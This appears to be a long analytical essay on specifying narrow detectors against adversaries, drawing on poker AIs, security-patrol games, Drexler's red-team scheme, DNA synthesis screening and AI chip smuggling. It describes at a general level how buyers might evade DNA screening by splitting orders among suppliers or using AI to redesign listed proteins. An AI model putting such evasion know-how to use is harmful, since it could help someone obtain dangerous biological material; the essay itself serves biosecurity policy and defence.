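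*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Libratus surprised the professionals with overbets, which are bets much larger than usual. In an interview it quotes, Brown recalled that top players had long ignored going all in because they associated it with bad players. *AI Finds A Way* presents this as AI exploiting patterns in human expectations. But Libratus had learned its strategy without human data, so it could surprise professionals without information about what they expected.

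Pluribus extended the approach to six players, where the minimax guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each pick one independently will probably end up unevenly spaced. Pluribus still won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (with a standard error of 25) over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. Carnegie Mellon University, which built Pluribus with Facebook, drew these opponents from a pool of 13, all of whom had won more than $1 million.

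Pluribus used a small adversary model but did not adapt to the habits of individual opponents. Its search allowed for each player to switch among four strategies for the rest of a hand: the program's own blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. Considering even these few possibilities made Pluribus less likely to play in a lopsided way that an opponent could punish. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus therefore achieved superhuman skill against people without a broad model or much computing power.

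Poker is easier than detection in one important respect, because the range of hidden information is known. A poker program sees every bet, and only the opponents' cards are hidden. Those cards come from a known deck, and the rules fix what every possible hand is worth. A bank, by contrast, sees a deposit and has to decide whether it belongs to a laundering scheme at all. The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus are strong evidence that a narrow system can act well against clever people, but weaker evidence that it can recognise what they are doing.

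The board game Diplomacy shows the limits of robust play. Seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and then move at the same time, so a player can hardly win without persuading others to help. An early program from Meta taught itself the seven-player game without negotiation or human data. It settled on a style of play that did badly among players trained on human games, much like someone who picks the wrong spacing on the ring. Meta's later program, Cicero, presented in 2022, predicted moves with a model of how people play and negotiated with a language model trained further on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

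Cicero needed a model of people because its results depended on their cooperation. A silent detector can act on its evidence without the adversary's cooperation. If the designer also has the detector write to customers, ask what an order is for and judge the replies, its job becomes more like Cicero's in Diplomacy. A company can avoid this by having a person handle the conversation or by asking for documents that somebody else can verify.

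### Patrols at an airport, a harbour and wildlife parks

Security agencies have put the leadership idea into practice. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. Suppose one patrol must cover two airport terminals. An attacker would gain 3 from attacking the larger terminal when it is unguarded, 1 from attacking the smaller one when it is unguarded, and nothing from attacking a guarded terminal. The patrol should spend 75% of its time at the larger terminal. An attacker then expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 there and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 at the other, so watching the schedule for weeks gives no advantage. As in the inspection game, the defender has to know what the targets are worth to the attacker.

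Los Angeles International Airport adopted a system of this kind, called ARMOR, in August 2007. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built it to randomise police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. ARMOR treated attackers as people who would always choose the best target available to them. Attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can say how many it prevented. Its adoption shows that a police force could use such a schedule, but is little evidence of whether real attackers behave as the calculation assumes.

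The US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in Boston harbour with a related system, PROTECT, in 2011. PROTECT used a looser assumption called quantal response, under which attackers choose better targets more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, reported that a team of mock attackers rated the patrols as a stronger deterrent after the Coast Guard adopted the system than before. This is better evidence than adoption alone, although it is the professional opinion of people who were not planning a real attack.

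Poaching happens often enough to produce real data. When Tambe's group tried its wildlife system, PAWS, in Uganda in 2014, rangers found the planned routes hard to walk because they took too little account of terrain. The researchers then added features such as ridges and streams. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar et al., 2017) compared 41 ways of predicting poaching from ranger records in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Decision trees, which sort places by a series of simple questions, predicted attacks better than models of human choice like quantal response. In a field test, rangers using their predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares that poachers had not yet set. The test lasted one month and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much poaching the system prevents, but it suggests that a useful prediction of human behaviour may need only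 records of where that behaviour has happened before.

Laboratory experiments have compared prediction with robust planning more directly. Pita and colleagues (2012) proposed MATCH, a robust planner that limits the damage from a surprising choice of target instead of predicting the choice. If an attacker picks a target that is worse for them than their best option, the defender's extra loss cannot exceed a set multiple of what the attacker gave up. MATCH beat the leading planner that relied on a model of human choice, even when that planner had plenty of data.

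Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better model called SUQR. It says that the probability of attacking a target is proportional to

exp(*w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty)

where coverage is the chance that a defender is there, and the three weights come from people's earlier choices. In experiments with 547 people playing 11,102 games, a planner that used SUQR did significantly better than MATCH. Security intelligence experts chose more rationally than the workers whom the researchers had recruited online. Against the experts, the SUQR planner still beat one that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller.

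These results give premise 3 some support, since the defender did better by modelling people than by only preparing for surprises. They are much less favourable to premise 4, that the ability to model people carries over from one threat to another. SUQR describes human behaviour with only three numbers. It can't distinguish a poacher from a tax cheat, and anyone who stole it would learn very little. The defender's smaller advantage among experts is a warning, however, because a serious adversary is more like an intelligence officer than someone playing online for small sums, and may know that the defender has a model.

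### Limiting what the adversary can physically do

A government can also make the adversary's thinking less important by controlling the means available to it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes this for an extreme case, a world containing superintelligent agents that do not share human values. He argues that such agents need not threaten the world if people have first used AI of similar ability to build strong defences, meant to ensure physical security whatever hostile actors prefer.

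Preparation begins with a design competition between a red team, which looks for ways to attack, and a blue team, which looks for ways to stop those attacks. Drexler would bias the simulations in the red team's favour, for instance by giving its weapons better physics than the real world allows, but would give the blue team far greater resources. The defenders would then build the winning security measures before anyone needed them, with more capacity than the tests called for. Continuing surveillance would collect enough information to put "reliable (yet not excessively conservative) upper bounds" on the physical capabilities of actors who can't be trusted. The worst attacks the red team found would help the defenders decide which capabilities were threatening, and security forces would act when someone came too close to having them.

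The detector in this scheme has a different task from the bank's. Suppose a project becomes dangerous only with 10,000 advanced chips. An inspector who can show that a company has at most 2,000 does not have to find out what the company wants them for. Location checks on chips could help establish the count. Where this approach is available, it is probably the most effective way to avoid premise 3, because a physical quantity does not depend on its owner's honesty or intentions.

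Five companies with 2,000 chips each could still pool them. A limit on each actor is not enough unless the inspector also knows who might be working together. The bank had the same problem with the three friends. An inspector can avoid judging these relationships by setting the limit so low that no plausible group could reach the dangerous total, but a limit that low restricts more honest users. Drexler acknowledges that crude security measures might need strong interventions or tight constraints on what people may own, but expects better-designed measures to be milder.

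Counting is also open to deception. In Avenhaus and colleagues' treatment of material accountancy, the inspector works from data that the inspected party may have manipulated to hide illegal acts. A false inventory is easier to test than a false claim about intentions, because the inspector can count the items, but somebody still has to recognise whether the chips in the boxes work. A mandate based on physical limits therefore still has a *d*, but it applies to an object, and a specialist who knows nothing about human strategy can work on improving it.

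Physical limits do little where honest people need the dangerous capability. A university virology laboratory may have most of what a red team would ask for, and confiscating it would end useful research. When capability no longer distinguishes researchers from attackers, the detector has to consider purpose again, or a licensing office has to do so before anyone acquires the equipment. Drexler's scheme also gives the guardian a lot of authority, because establishing what everyone is able to do requires looking in many places. He leaves the legal and constitutional questions open.

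### Moving the breadth to design time

A sceptic can reply that Drexler has only moved the general system to an earlier stage. His red team has to find attacks that draw on any field of science and engineering, and he describes it as working at a superintelligent level. He adds that a thorough search would need a good approximation, at least on paper, to what Bostrom calls technological completion. The red team would have to work out designs for nearly everything that anybody could eventually build, which no narrow system could do.

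The reply is correct about how much ability the work requires, but when and where the work happens also matters. A red team can operate in a closed laboratory on simulated targets, without access to customers' records or power to stop a shipment. It can spend months on an answer, and people can check its attacks before changing the detector. The deployed detector receives only the conclusions, perhaps as a list of materials and quantities, so someone who steals it gets the list but not the system that produced it. A designer who cares mostly about privacy and abuse of power gains a lot from this arrangement.

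A designer who fears losing control of a general AI system gains less, because someone still has to build one and keep it safe while it studies how to cause catastrophes. Its records would be extremely dangerous. The list of materials to watch may also be dangerous, because a reader could learn from it which materials are useful for an attack. Drexler's proposal assumes that defenders have systems this capable before their enemies do and can prepare unopposed. If the enemies already have comparable systems, they can search for attacks while the defenders prepare.

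Whether the detector stays narrow depends largely on how often the red team has to work. If the red team runs once and its conclusions hold for ten years, the detector is narrow for nearly all of its life. But if new technology makes those conclusions obsolete every week, the general system is in effect part of the detector, and the owners should include that system's abilities when they describe the detector. For threats that change slowly, a red team of human specialists may be enough, as it was for testing the Boston patrols.

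### Moves that nobody has listed

All of the numerical results above come from games whose moves were specified in advance. In von Stengel's game, a thief chooses each day whether to steal. PROTECT's attackers choose among places in a harbour, and the subjects who played against MATCH chose among targets on a screen. A minimax strategy protects against the worst move on its list, but a real adversary can look for moves that aren't on the list.

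Libratus did face a limited kind of unlisted move. Its simplified game contained only some bet sizes, while the professionals could bet any whole number of dollars they had. An older method treated an unexpected bet as the nearest one on the list. Libratus instead added the actual bet to the game and solved the rest of the hand again. Brown and Sandholm compared the two methods in a small game by leaving out one of three bet sizes and letting the opponent use it. Against a worst-case opponent, the older method lost up to 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Libratus's method lost at most 119.

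This is encouraging for designers whose adversaries vary an amount. A detector can work out a response to a deposit of $8,700 or a shipment of 340 chips without having seen that number before. But Libratus could calculate the consequences of an unfamiliar bet because the rules of poker determine what a bet of any size does. The bank has no such rules for working out what a launderer can do after buying a shop, which comes with a cash till, a history of honest sales and perhaps an employee who suspects nothing. Someone has to notice that buying the shop was a move at all, and premise 3 still seems right about that.

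A designer can reduce how often this happens by guarding a step that many different moves share, such as the deposit that most laundering schemes need. Physical limits also help, because tricks that nobody has thought of may still require the same materials. But such a limit can fail even if the adversary does nothing clever. If an engineer publishes a way to do the dangerous thing with half the chips, a previously safe limit may become useless within months.

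The designer can also let adversaries reveal the missing moves. Brown and Sandholm in effect used four professionals as a red team for Libratus. Each night of the match, Libratus chose some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used most and that were farthest from those on its list, and computed responses to them. These responses worked against every opponent, not only the one who had found the gap, and they required no theory of why anyone had bet that amount.

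That worked because every unusual bet was visible, but a company that screens DNA orders may never learn that it filled a dangerous one.

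## Specifying a detector for split and disguised DNA orders

DNA synthesis companies try to stop dangerous orders before they ship, because they may never hear what a customer did with the DNA. A researcher orders DNA by pasting a sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, into a web page, and a tube of DNA with that sequence arrives in the post. Most customers want it for work such as developing a vaccine or a gene therapy. The DNA for a complete poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

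Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how DNA suppliers usually screen orders. The supplier compares each order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

A DNA order specifies what the customer wants, while a cash deposit looks the same whatever the money is for, so a DNA company has evidence that a bank lacks. Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points at which someone might interrupt the making of a biological weapon, from the supply of pipettes to that of biosafety cabinets. IFP reports that they found none as promising as synthetic DNA, partly because an order for pipettes reveals so little.

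### Matching an order against a list

The simplest detector measures how closely each part of an order resembles any entry on a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It needs no knowledge of people, and it needs very little knowledge of biology because biologists have already chosen the sequences on the list.

Choosing which sequences to flag is hard because a dangerous microbe has many genes that do nothing dangerous, and it shares some of them with harmless relatives. US guidance from 2024 let suppliers pick their own screening software. It also let them exempt sequences that technically counted as "of concern" but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Two careful suppliers could therefore treat the same order differently.

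For known pathogens, however, a fairly complete list is a realistic aim. About 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in humans, and only a small fraction of them threaten public health on a large scale. IFP reports that the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group, has already categorised more than 1.1 million sequences. Premise 2 of the argument, that nobody can list the evasions in advance, is therefore weak when applied to the natural pathogens a customer might want, but much stronger when applied to the ways a customer might disguise the order.

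Gammack mentions two disguises. A customer might split a dangerous design among suppliers so that each sees only a harmless-looking part, or someone might use AI to redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its function. The redesign is possible in principle because genes are instructions for building proteins, and proteins with rather different sequences can sometimes do the same job.

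### Recognising a hazard without understanding it

A list of dangerous sequences is somewhat dangerous, since a reader could learn from it what to look for. Orders can be confidential too, because they may reveal products that companies have not yet patented. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) presents SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with a list without revealing the orders to the list's owner or the list to customers.

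The supplier's software first cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a code. The same piece always produces the same code under a given secret key, but without the key nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the piece. To calculate the codes, the software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a set of key servers. The servers apply the key without learning what the piece was, and the software then removes the disguise. No single server holds the whole key. In one arrangement, the calculation needs any three of five servers.

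The software then sends the codes to a database that contains only the codes of hazardous pieces. The database compares the codes, not the DNA sequences themselves, and returns one of three answers (accepted, alert or denied) with a signed record that the screening took place. Scientists could add a newly discovered threat without telling the database's operators what it was, although every hazard in the version that Baum and colleagues tested was already public.

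This largely answers Aguirre's concern that a narrow system can still hold dangerous biological knowledge, because someone who stole the database without the key would have only unreadable codes. The detector's capability scope would also be hard to reduce. The supplier's part of the system needs so little computing power that it can run on a $50 computer inside a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

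SecureDNA's designers built the biological knowledge into the database in advance. For some of the hazards, they predicted altered versions that would probably still work and added those too. They also removed pieces that occur in harmless genes, to avoid false alarms. SecureDNA therefore moves the broad work to the design stage, as Drexler's red team would, but on a much smaller scale.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. Over 99% of the sequences passed, and the system would have denied 0.41%. They found no random false alarms. Every denied gene came from a close relative of the hazard it matched, and the system flagged none of the orders that used DNA only to store data.

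But suppliers had filled these orders, and presumably nearly all of the customers were honest. The alarms correctly flagged the DNA, but they were not evidence that anything was wrong with the customers. The test also measured how often the system interferes with ordinary business, not how well it would withstand someone trying to defeat it.

SecureDNA uses exemption tokens to let honest customers order DNA it would otherwise block. Suppose a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine needs DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. Its biosafety officer can sign a token covering those strains. Members of the laboratory then attach the token to their orders, and the system allows the matching sequences if they are going to the laboratory's registered address. The biosafety officer decides whether the researchers are trustworthy, and the software only checks that someone with the authority to make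 that decision has approved them.

### Orders divided among suppliers

Dividing an order among suppliers gives more companies a chance to refuse part of it, so the tactic helps a buyer evade screening only if each piece is much harder to recognise than the whole. SecureDNA addresses part of the problem by screening for small pieces, which lets each supplier refuse a recognisable piece without pooling order data with other suppliers. However, small pieces generally carry less evidence than a whole gene, and some evidence appears only when someone compares several orders.

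Suppliers would submit a coded description of each order to a shared record, or clearinghouse, which would search for pieces that belong to the same listed hazard. If enough pieces turned up, it would alert the suppliers before they shipped. This resembles adding up cash that several friends have deposited at different banks, but DNA orders are easier to link. Any $9,000 can be added to any other $9,000, so a bank needs to show that the friends know each other. Pieces of a gene go together only if their sequences fit, so the clearinghouse can link orders by their contents even when the customers give different names.

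Legitimate orders will sometimes look like a disguised split order. Two universities studying the same virus may order neighbouring parts of its genome in the same month, and a single laboratory may divide an order because one supplier is cheaper and another is faster. The record needs some way to exclude these cases, and existing approvals could explain many of them. If every piece went to a laboratory with permission to work on that virus, the record could clear the orders without inferring the researchers' motives.

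A clearinghouse for listed hazards therefore needs little more capability than a single company's detector, but much more authority, because it draws on the orders of competing companies in several countries. Encryption can limit what its operators learn. Baum and colleagues discuss a related idea, in which suppliers keep encrypted records that trusted parties could unlock after a catastrophe to trace the DNA or check old orders for newly recognised hazards. A clearinghouse, however, has to compare orders before the parcel leaves, so suppliers must report promptly and agree on who acts when an alert concerns all of them. IFP considers detecting split orders as much a coordination problem as a technical one, and reports that early work on an industry-wide clearinghouse has begun.

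### Redesigned proteins

The shared record still needs a known hazard to compare the pieces with. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a Microsoft-led study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, tested what happens when AI makes a known hazard look unfamiliar. The researchers used AI design tools to produce new versions of natural proteins of concern, with sequences that had little in common with the originals, and ran them through existing screening tools.

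At first, some of the tools failed to detect the redesigned sequences reliably. Developers wrote and deployed patches during the project. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that were more likely, by computer-based measures, to keep a function like the natural protein's.

The researchers calculated the 97% detection rate only for the redesigned sequences that seemed more likely to work, not for all of them. This is sensible, since a toxin that no longer functions is not much of a threat, but it makes the result depend on how well computers can predict function. The rate is also an average across tools, so individual tools can do worse. If three hypothetical tools caught everything and a fourth caught 88%, they would average 97%, but a customer of the company using the fourth would face only that tool. The rate also applies only to sequences that particular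 design tools produced. It doesn't measure the chance of catching a person, who may choose other tools or try more than once.

The project also did not establish that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. Some evidence suggests that many would not be. In laboratory experiments that IFP describes, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function. The sample was small, and the design tools in the Microsoft-led study dated from around 2023. IFP concludes that AI-enabled evasion is not the most urgent problem today, but expects that better AI could quickly change this.

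The patches probably required a better comparison rather than a much broader system. Developers improved their existing screening tools during a single project, without replacing them with a general model of biology. Every redesigned protein was derived from a known one, so the tools still had something to compare it with. A tool that looks for more distant similarities is still doing the same job. This is evidence against the idea that each new trick forces a detector to become more general, at least while the tricks start from something on the list.

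### Predicting what a sequence does

A protein designed from scratch may have no relative on the list of known hazards. Baum and colleagues expect such designs to gradually undermine their own system, although they think screening against known hazards could be useful for many years first. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also predicts that list-based screening will miss AI-generated agents over time. To catch these designs, a detector has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do in a living thing.

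A detector begins to need broad knowledge of biology when it has to predict a sequence's function. Harmful effects are too varied for one simple test, and the detector has to distinguish them from the effects of medicines, industrial enzymes and proteins that no one has studied. IFP names Fourth Eon Bio, which Sentinel Bio funds, as a company working on screening by function. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report about Radical Numerics, a start-up that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Neither example shows how well such a predictor would work against an adversary.

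A good predictor would be much more worth stealing than SecureDNA's codes. If it can tell a working toxin from a failed one, it may also help someone make a toxin. Removing its hazardous knowledge could remove what makes it useful as a detector. Its owner may therefore want to keep it in one secure place, even though suppliers would find their own copies more convenient.

Function prediction is also hard to combine with the defences against split orders. Baum and colleagues point out that a tool which needs a complete sequence can't assess a design that arrives in parts. The parts have to be pooled first, and for an unknown hazard no list shows which ones belong together. Function prediction also makes it harder to keep orders private. SecureDNA can keep them secret because it can match codes without interpreting the DNA, but a predictor, at least with ordinary methods, has to read the sequence.

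Baum and colleagues suggest that developers of protein design tools control access and log hazardous designs so that screeners can add them to their lists. The deployed detector could then continue to match codes. This would work only for designs from participating developers' tools, but it shows that a company can use the results of broad biology without using a broad biological model to screen its orders.

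Even a detector that contained such a model would not need to understand people, so Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie could do this part of the work.

### Judging the customer

Some failures in checking customers are so basic that preventing them doesn't require a model of the adversary. In 2025, staff of Sentinel Bio had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to their shared office space without being asked any questions. A clerk could have found out by phone that the address was not a virology laboratory.

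Proper checks take more work, because a reviewer looks at the customer's publications and employer and whether they are on a sanctions list. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 for a human reviewer to $1.18, while matching or exceeding human accuracy. The information gathering that AI could do without human help cost about $0.20. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. On a $70 order, the human check would add 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

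The saving matters because cost is one of the main reasons suppliers skip these checks. The accuracy result is harder to interpret because the standard is human reviewers. That is reasonable for sorting ordinary customers, but someone who has prepared a false history may fool both a person and an AI system. Testing whether the system catches such people would require impostors who know roughly what the reviewer looks for and have had time to prepare.

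Pooling can help with false identities. IFP proposes a central credential that researchers would obtain once and use with every supplier. This would save repeated checks and make suspicious activity across suppliers easier to see. A false claim to work at a university is easier to expose if the university has to confirm it. The detector would compare records, as it does with DNA, but a system that reads publications and institutional web pages will probably use a general-purpose model whose capability scope is far wider than this task.

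A detector starts to need a model of people when all the records are true. A virologist with a real post and an approved project may still plan to misuse the DNA. To notice this, the detector would have to judge whether the order makes sense for the project, what else the person might want the DNA for, and whether an odd explanation comes from dishonesty or from an unusual experiment.

But a more capable model at the supplier might have little evidence to use. The order and the credentials are genuine, and the warning signs, if any exist, may be in the researcher's conversations or behaviour at work. The supplier would have to greatly extend the detector's authority to give it access to these. Colleagues and the institution's biosafety officer already see some of them, and can ask to look in the freezer. For customers like this, improving the approval behind an exemption token is more useful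 than making the supplier's software better at judging intent.

### Suppliers that do not screen

These defences work only at companies that use them. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without disclosing it. They add that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, are not explicitly required to screen, often because national policy has not yet addressed screening rather than because anyone opposes it.

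Baum and colleagues give a more comforting estimate: members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, monitor about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Both figures can be right, since large companies produce most of the DNA. But the share of companies is more relevant here, because someone who wants to avoid screening can order from a small supplier as easily as from a large one.

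IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, with 90% of suppliers able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the inspection game, this is roughly *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9. A dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier would then fail 72% of the time. If a refusal had no consequences and the customer tried three suppliers, the chance of at least one success would still be about 63%. The target is much more valuable if suppliers report suspicious orders and the police act on the reports, so that few people get a third attempt.

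IFP's model includes such effects. In it, an adversary may give up before trying, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or try again after a refusal. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes little difference in the model, but protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50% or 60%. The exact curve depends on how likely adversaries are to be deterred, which is very hard to measure because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

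An important part of IFP's plan is that attackers don't know which suppliers screen. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen. This conflicts with any rule that buyers must use approved suppliers, since honest buyers need to know which suppliers are approved. A government could reduce the conflict by requiring every supplier to screen, so that a list of approved suppliers would no longer show attackers which ones to avoid.

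### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has not yet done this. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), encouraged suppliers to adopt screening and required recipients of federal life-sciences research grants to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers only had to attest that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

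The replacement came late. The older standard was due to switch from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026, which would have required suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Such a requirement is much easier to write than a test that suppliers can use to meet it. Eleven days before the switch was due, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

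On 5 November the White House issued a new national policy, NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send red teams to test suppliers. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

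For a designer, this settles several questions that the 2024 framework left to each company, including what belongs on the list and who checks the detector. It does less about split orders. Screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which will give the government some view of orders across suppliers. But the government will see only the orders that screeners flag, and each piece of a well-divided order may look harmless.

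When the policy came out, Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped create SecureDNA, warned that someone could still split an order among suppliers, though he thought the policy would make misuse harder. His warning is reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. The policy also doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, and a later administration could revise it.

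A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), would go further on split orders. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 29 January 2026, with Amy Klobuchar as co-sponsor. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. Suppliers would also have to support "privacy-preserving split-order detection" and undergo audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a more comprehensive system.

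The duty to support split-order detection would give a clearinghouse the legal basis it lacks. The clearinghouse would add little to NSTM-6 if it received only flagged orders, but with coded descriptions of every order it could find pieces that no single supplier thought suspicious. The rules would also need to state how long it may keep orders, who may search them, and whether it may use them for anything else, because a complete record of the industry's purchases would interest competitors and intelligence agencies as well as biosecurity officers.

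The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) criticises the bill for not addressing AI-enabled evasion. This gap is real, but IFP gives a good reason not to make it the first priority. As long as many suppliers do not screen at all, an adversary does not need AI to get past a detector. The law could leave the technical standard to a body that can change it more easily. NTI wants Congress to direct NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences and Commerce to review the rules every two years. Frequent revision risks what Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, calls regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules.

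The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

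### Pooling and judgement

For DNA orders, the evasions fall into fairly distinct groups according to what would expose them.

| What the adversary does | What would expose it | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| Divides a listed sequence among suppliers | The pieces side by side | Pooled orders |
| Redesigns a listed protein | A distant resemblance to the original | A better comparison |
| Claims a false identity or employer | Records that the customer doesn't control | Pooled credentials |
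| Orders a harmful protein with no listed relative | What the protein would do | Judgement about biology |
| Divides that protein among suppliers | The assembled sequence and what it would do | Pooled orders, then judgement about biology |
| Uses a genuine position for a harmful purpose | The person's plans or conduct | Judgement about people |

Premise 3, that recognising a new evasion takes a model of what people want and how they plan, clearly holds only in the last row. Detecting split orders mostly requires shared data, even though they look like the most strategic of these evasions. Detecting unfamiliar proteins does require a broad system, but the breadth it needs is in biology. No row requires one system to understand both proteins and people, so a designer can separate the two kinds of judgement and keep both out of the detector that handles every order.

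A workable mandate for the detector might read: "Compare each order with the current list, alone and together with the orders in the shared record. Hold any match that no valid approval covers, and send it to the biosecurity officer." A separate laboratory could run the biological predictor and add its findings to the list, while institutions decide whom to approve. The detector would still miss a new kind of protein until the laboratory had considered something like it, and it would let through an order from a researcher whose institution had wrongly trusted them.

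## Specifying a detector for smuggled AI chips

An order for AI chips contains much less evidence of the customer's intentions than a DNA order does, because a smuggler and an honest data centre buy the same product. The detector therefore has to determine where the chips are going or, after the sale, where they are.

AI chips are the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted their export to China since October 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for the most advanced AI models, both military and civilian.

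Whether a chip may be exported to China depends on its model and the date. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to an older generation than its Blackwell chips, such as the B200. In January 2026, BIS formally opened the way for H200 exports to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), but Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### Front companies and missing servers

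Smuggling usually starts with a legal sale. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into Malaysia or another country where it can legally own them. It then relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

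In the largest indictment so far, the US Department of Justice in 2026 charged people at Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting about $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. However, prosecutors also allege that brokers took to China most of the servers that the front company ordered for the defendants. These allegations are not court findings.

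The prosecutors add that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers. A detector could have flagged this by comparing the company's purchases with the size of its data centres, without judging anyone's honesty.

A similar comparison raised questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of them went to China.

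Inspections do not always stop a sale. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI counts the chips as smuggled. A buyer who expects a visit can fake the installation, for example by setting up the servers for the day and shipping them a week later, or by filling the racks with imitations.

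### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

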